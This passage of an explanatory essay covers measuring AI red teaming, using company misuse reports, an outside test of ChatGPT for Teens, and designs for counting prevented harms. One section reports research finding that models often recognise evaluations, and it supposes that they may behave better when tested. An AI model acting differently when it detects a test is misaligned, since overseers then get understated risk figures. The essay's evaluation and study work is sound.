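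These findings suggest that a team that spends all its time on jailbreaks is preparing for the wrong opponents. They don't show how much time the team should spend on jailbreaks, because the cases came from news reports and social media. A deepfake of a president gets reported, but quietly getting past a chatbot's filters usually doesn't. Safeguards may also have stopped many attacks that would otherwise have been counted.

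Some of the cases didn't clearly break any rule. Consultants working for a sheriff in Philadelphia used AI to invent favourable news stories for her campaign website. A red team that counts only violations of company policy would record that as normal use.

By 2025 and 2026 the companies were publishing regular reports on misuse they had detected themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance of dissidents, weapons development and a network of fake dating apps. Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes one case, in which an operation linked to Iran used Claude to help target US naval forces. The company's investigators found that AI helped cyberattackers at every stage, not only in writing code that exploits a flaw, so they could work faster and against more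 targets. A red team that tests only whether the model will write such code would miss most of this help.

These reports don't show how common each type of misuse is. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. The report has about 40 pages on influence operations and only four on scams and fraud, which were common in the Google study. Fraud still happens, but it gets less space because it is less surprising than a government building weapons.

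OpenAI's recent reports suggest that its old fear of AI-assisted influence operations came true, but on a modest scale. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that wrote social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. In August 2026 the company banned Russian accounts that promoted a fake expert institute. The campaign was elaborate but seems to have reached few people (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)). Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed another Russian research centre, aimed at Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of the centre's output was original work by local staff who apparently didn't know whom they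 were working for. Testing ChatGPT could reveal that it would help to forge documents, as it did for this campaign, but not that the operators would also hire unsuspecting researchers.

Companies also tend to find the misuse they are looking for. If most of a firm's investigators specialise in influence operations, its reports will contain a lot of influence operations, whether or not they are the most common problem. Reports from victims, banks and the police would provide a partial check.

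A company could test its forecasts by writing down, before a launch, the kinds of misuse it expects, then comparing the list with what it has seen six months later. If the garden shop lists eight kinds and sees ten, five of which were on the list, it anticipated half of the kinds it saw. The three listed kinds it didn't see are harder to interpret, because they may have been unrealistic, prevented by the safeguards, or missed. The shop shouldn't stop testing for a rare but severe harm just because it hasn't seen one in six months.

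### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

Outsiders can also check whether safeguards work as the company claims. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns for children's safety online, had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts since July. After the launch, its Youth AI Safety Institute published a list of open questions in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, then ran the same prompts again. It tested more than 4,000 prompts in all and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

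The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* covers mental health tests for which three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts called for outside help. It gives the share of responses to those 201 prompts that offered each kind of help.

| What the response did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
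| Gave any professional or medical resource, including a hotline | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The design avoids several problems with success rates, because the prompts stayed the same and the experts decided in advance which ones needed a referral. The results are mixed. A fall of three percentage points on 201 prompts could easily be chance, but the falls of ten points are less likely to be. The institute's most widely reported finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the third row. ChatGPT had already missed 23% before the launch, so the finding points more to a continuing weakness than to a new one.

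A company that looked only at the averages might also miss large changes in both directions. The share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression and rose from 4% to 58% on prompts about drugs and alcohol.

The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused the differences. It also didn't measure how much its reviewers agreed. All the accounts were in the San Francisco area.

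Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that OpenAI objected to both the methods and the conclusions. The most serious dispute concerned alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour without triggering an alert. OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for longer than that. Since no account triggered an alert, the alerts must have failed for these accounts too, though the institute doesn't say how many there were. OpenAI has since added the delay to its help page, a small but useful change for parents who might have expected the alerts to work immediately.

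OpenAI has a better defence on age prediction. Testers registered as 19-year-olds and then behaved like younger teenagers for seven days, even saying they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. OpenAI says a prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test was too short to show that the system doesn't work, but it did show that a 13-year-old could spend a week without the full protections.

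OpenAI said its own larger-scale data showed an increase in the number of hotlines displayed to users under 18. This doesn't contradict the institute's results, because the number could rise if more teenagers raised a crisis, even if each of them was less likely to see a hotline. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how often it displays a hotline per crisis conversation and explaining how it identifies a crisis.

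Parents can set Study Hours, a period when ChatGPT acts as a tutor instead of giving answers. Teenagers could leave this mode by deleting one word from their message. The institute counted that as a failure, while OpenAI said it had made the feature flexible on purpose. Since they agree on what the feature does, more data can't settle whether it should work that way.

Outside testers also have interests. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that some of its funding comes from companies whose products it evaluates, and it belongs to an organisation that campaigns on the subject. The institute let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but not change the rating. Publishing the prompts and responses, with the most dangerous details removed, would let other people check the work without trusting either side.

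### Models that recognise tests

Outside testers and red teams both assume that a model behaves the same way with them as with other users, but that assumption has become less safe. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since, so they are probably better at this now.

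A model that recognises a test may behave no differently, but if it behaves better, the results will understate the risk it poses in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful response to 5% of dangerous requests in ordinary use, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the test prompts, the red team will measure an attack success rate of 2%. If a new version recognises 90%, the rate will fall to 0.5%. The company would report a fourfold improvement, although the new version would be as dangerous to the public as the old one.

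The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Many test prompts are short and blunt, or come from published collections that the model may have seen in training. The Youth AI Safety Institute made its tests more realistic by using ordinary accounts on the public product. But one of those accounts sent 450 prompts about many mental health conditions over several weeks, which a real teenager is very unlikely to do.

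A company can also compare its test results with a sample of real conversations, with suitable protection for users' privacy. If the model responds badly to similar requests more often in real use than in tests, something about the tests has made it behave better. Agreement between the two is reassuring if the sample contains enough dangerous requests, but it never will for very rare harms, such as help with a biological weapon.

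### Counting incidents that did not happen

A red team's main purpose is to prevent harm, which leaves very little evidence when it succeeds. If Microsoft had found Bing Chat's trouble with long conversations before the launch, it would have fixed the problem and hardly anyone would have heard about it. The public failures described earlier show how testing can fail, but they are a biased sample and can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

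The number of incidents after a launch is an unreliable measure of red teaming. It may rise because the company has improved its monitoring or because the product has become more popular. It may fall because criminals have moved to a competitor's model, which protects the company but not the public. If a company adds a red team, a new filter and more safety training in the same month, nobody can tell which of them changed the number of incidents.

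Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that tests of a model's immediate answers can't measure what happens when people use it. They recommend following red teaming with field tests, to learn how often the problems the red team found occur in ordinary use. The garden shop's red team, for example, found that the bot could recommend dangerous mixtures of cleaning products. A field test would show how many customers ask about such products and how many follow the advice. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues also want evaluators to agree at the start on what would probably have happened without the work.

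The most convincing study would take similar products that are about to launch, randomly assign half to an extra red-team exercise, and spend the same amount on ordinary testing for the rest. But serious incidents are rare, so the study would have to be very large. If 10% of launches normally led to a serious incident and red teaming halved that, it would take more than 400 launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No company has that many comparable products, though a regulator or an app store might have access to enough.

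A smaller study could use a more common outcome, the number of different failures that remain in each product. Independent testers could count these by attacking every product with a hidden set of tests, without knowing which products had received the extra exercise. The tests would need to include ordinary use, since *STAR* found that users' complaints barely resembled what red teams test. This would measure whether red teaming leaves products with fewer flaws, which is not quite the same as less harm but is much closer to it than a success rate.

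Leaving a known danger in place for the sake of an experiment would be wrong, so every developer would have to receive any serious finding straight away. For minor problems, a company could release a fix to randomly chosen users first and compare their complaints with those of other users over a few weeks. This would measure the effect of a single fix at little extra cost, because companies already release many updates gradually.

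One inexpensive way to test a red team is for someone outside it to plant flaws in a private copy of the product before an exercise, then count how many the team finds. If the team finds six out of ten, it probably misses a good share of the real flaws too. Some of the planted flaws should come from people who know about fraud, speak other languages or have dealt with angry customers, because if a manager invents all ten, the test will only show whether the team thinks like that manager.
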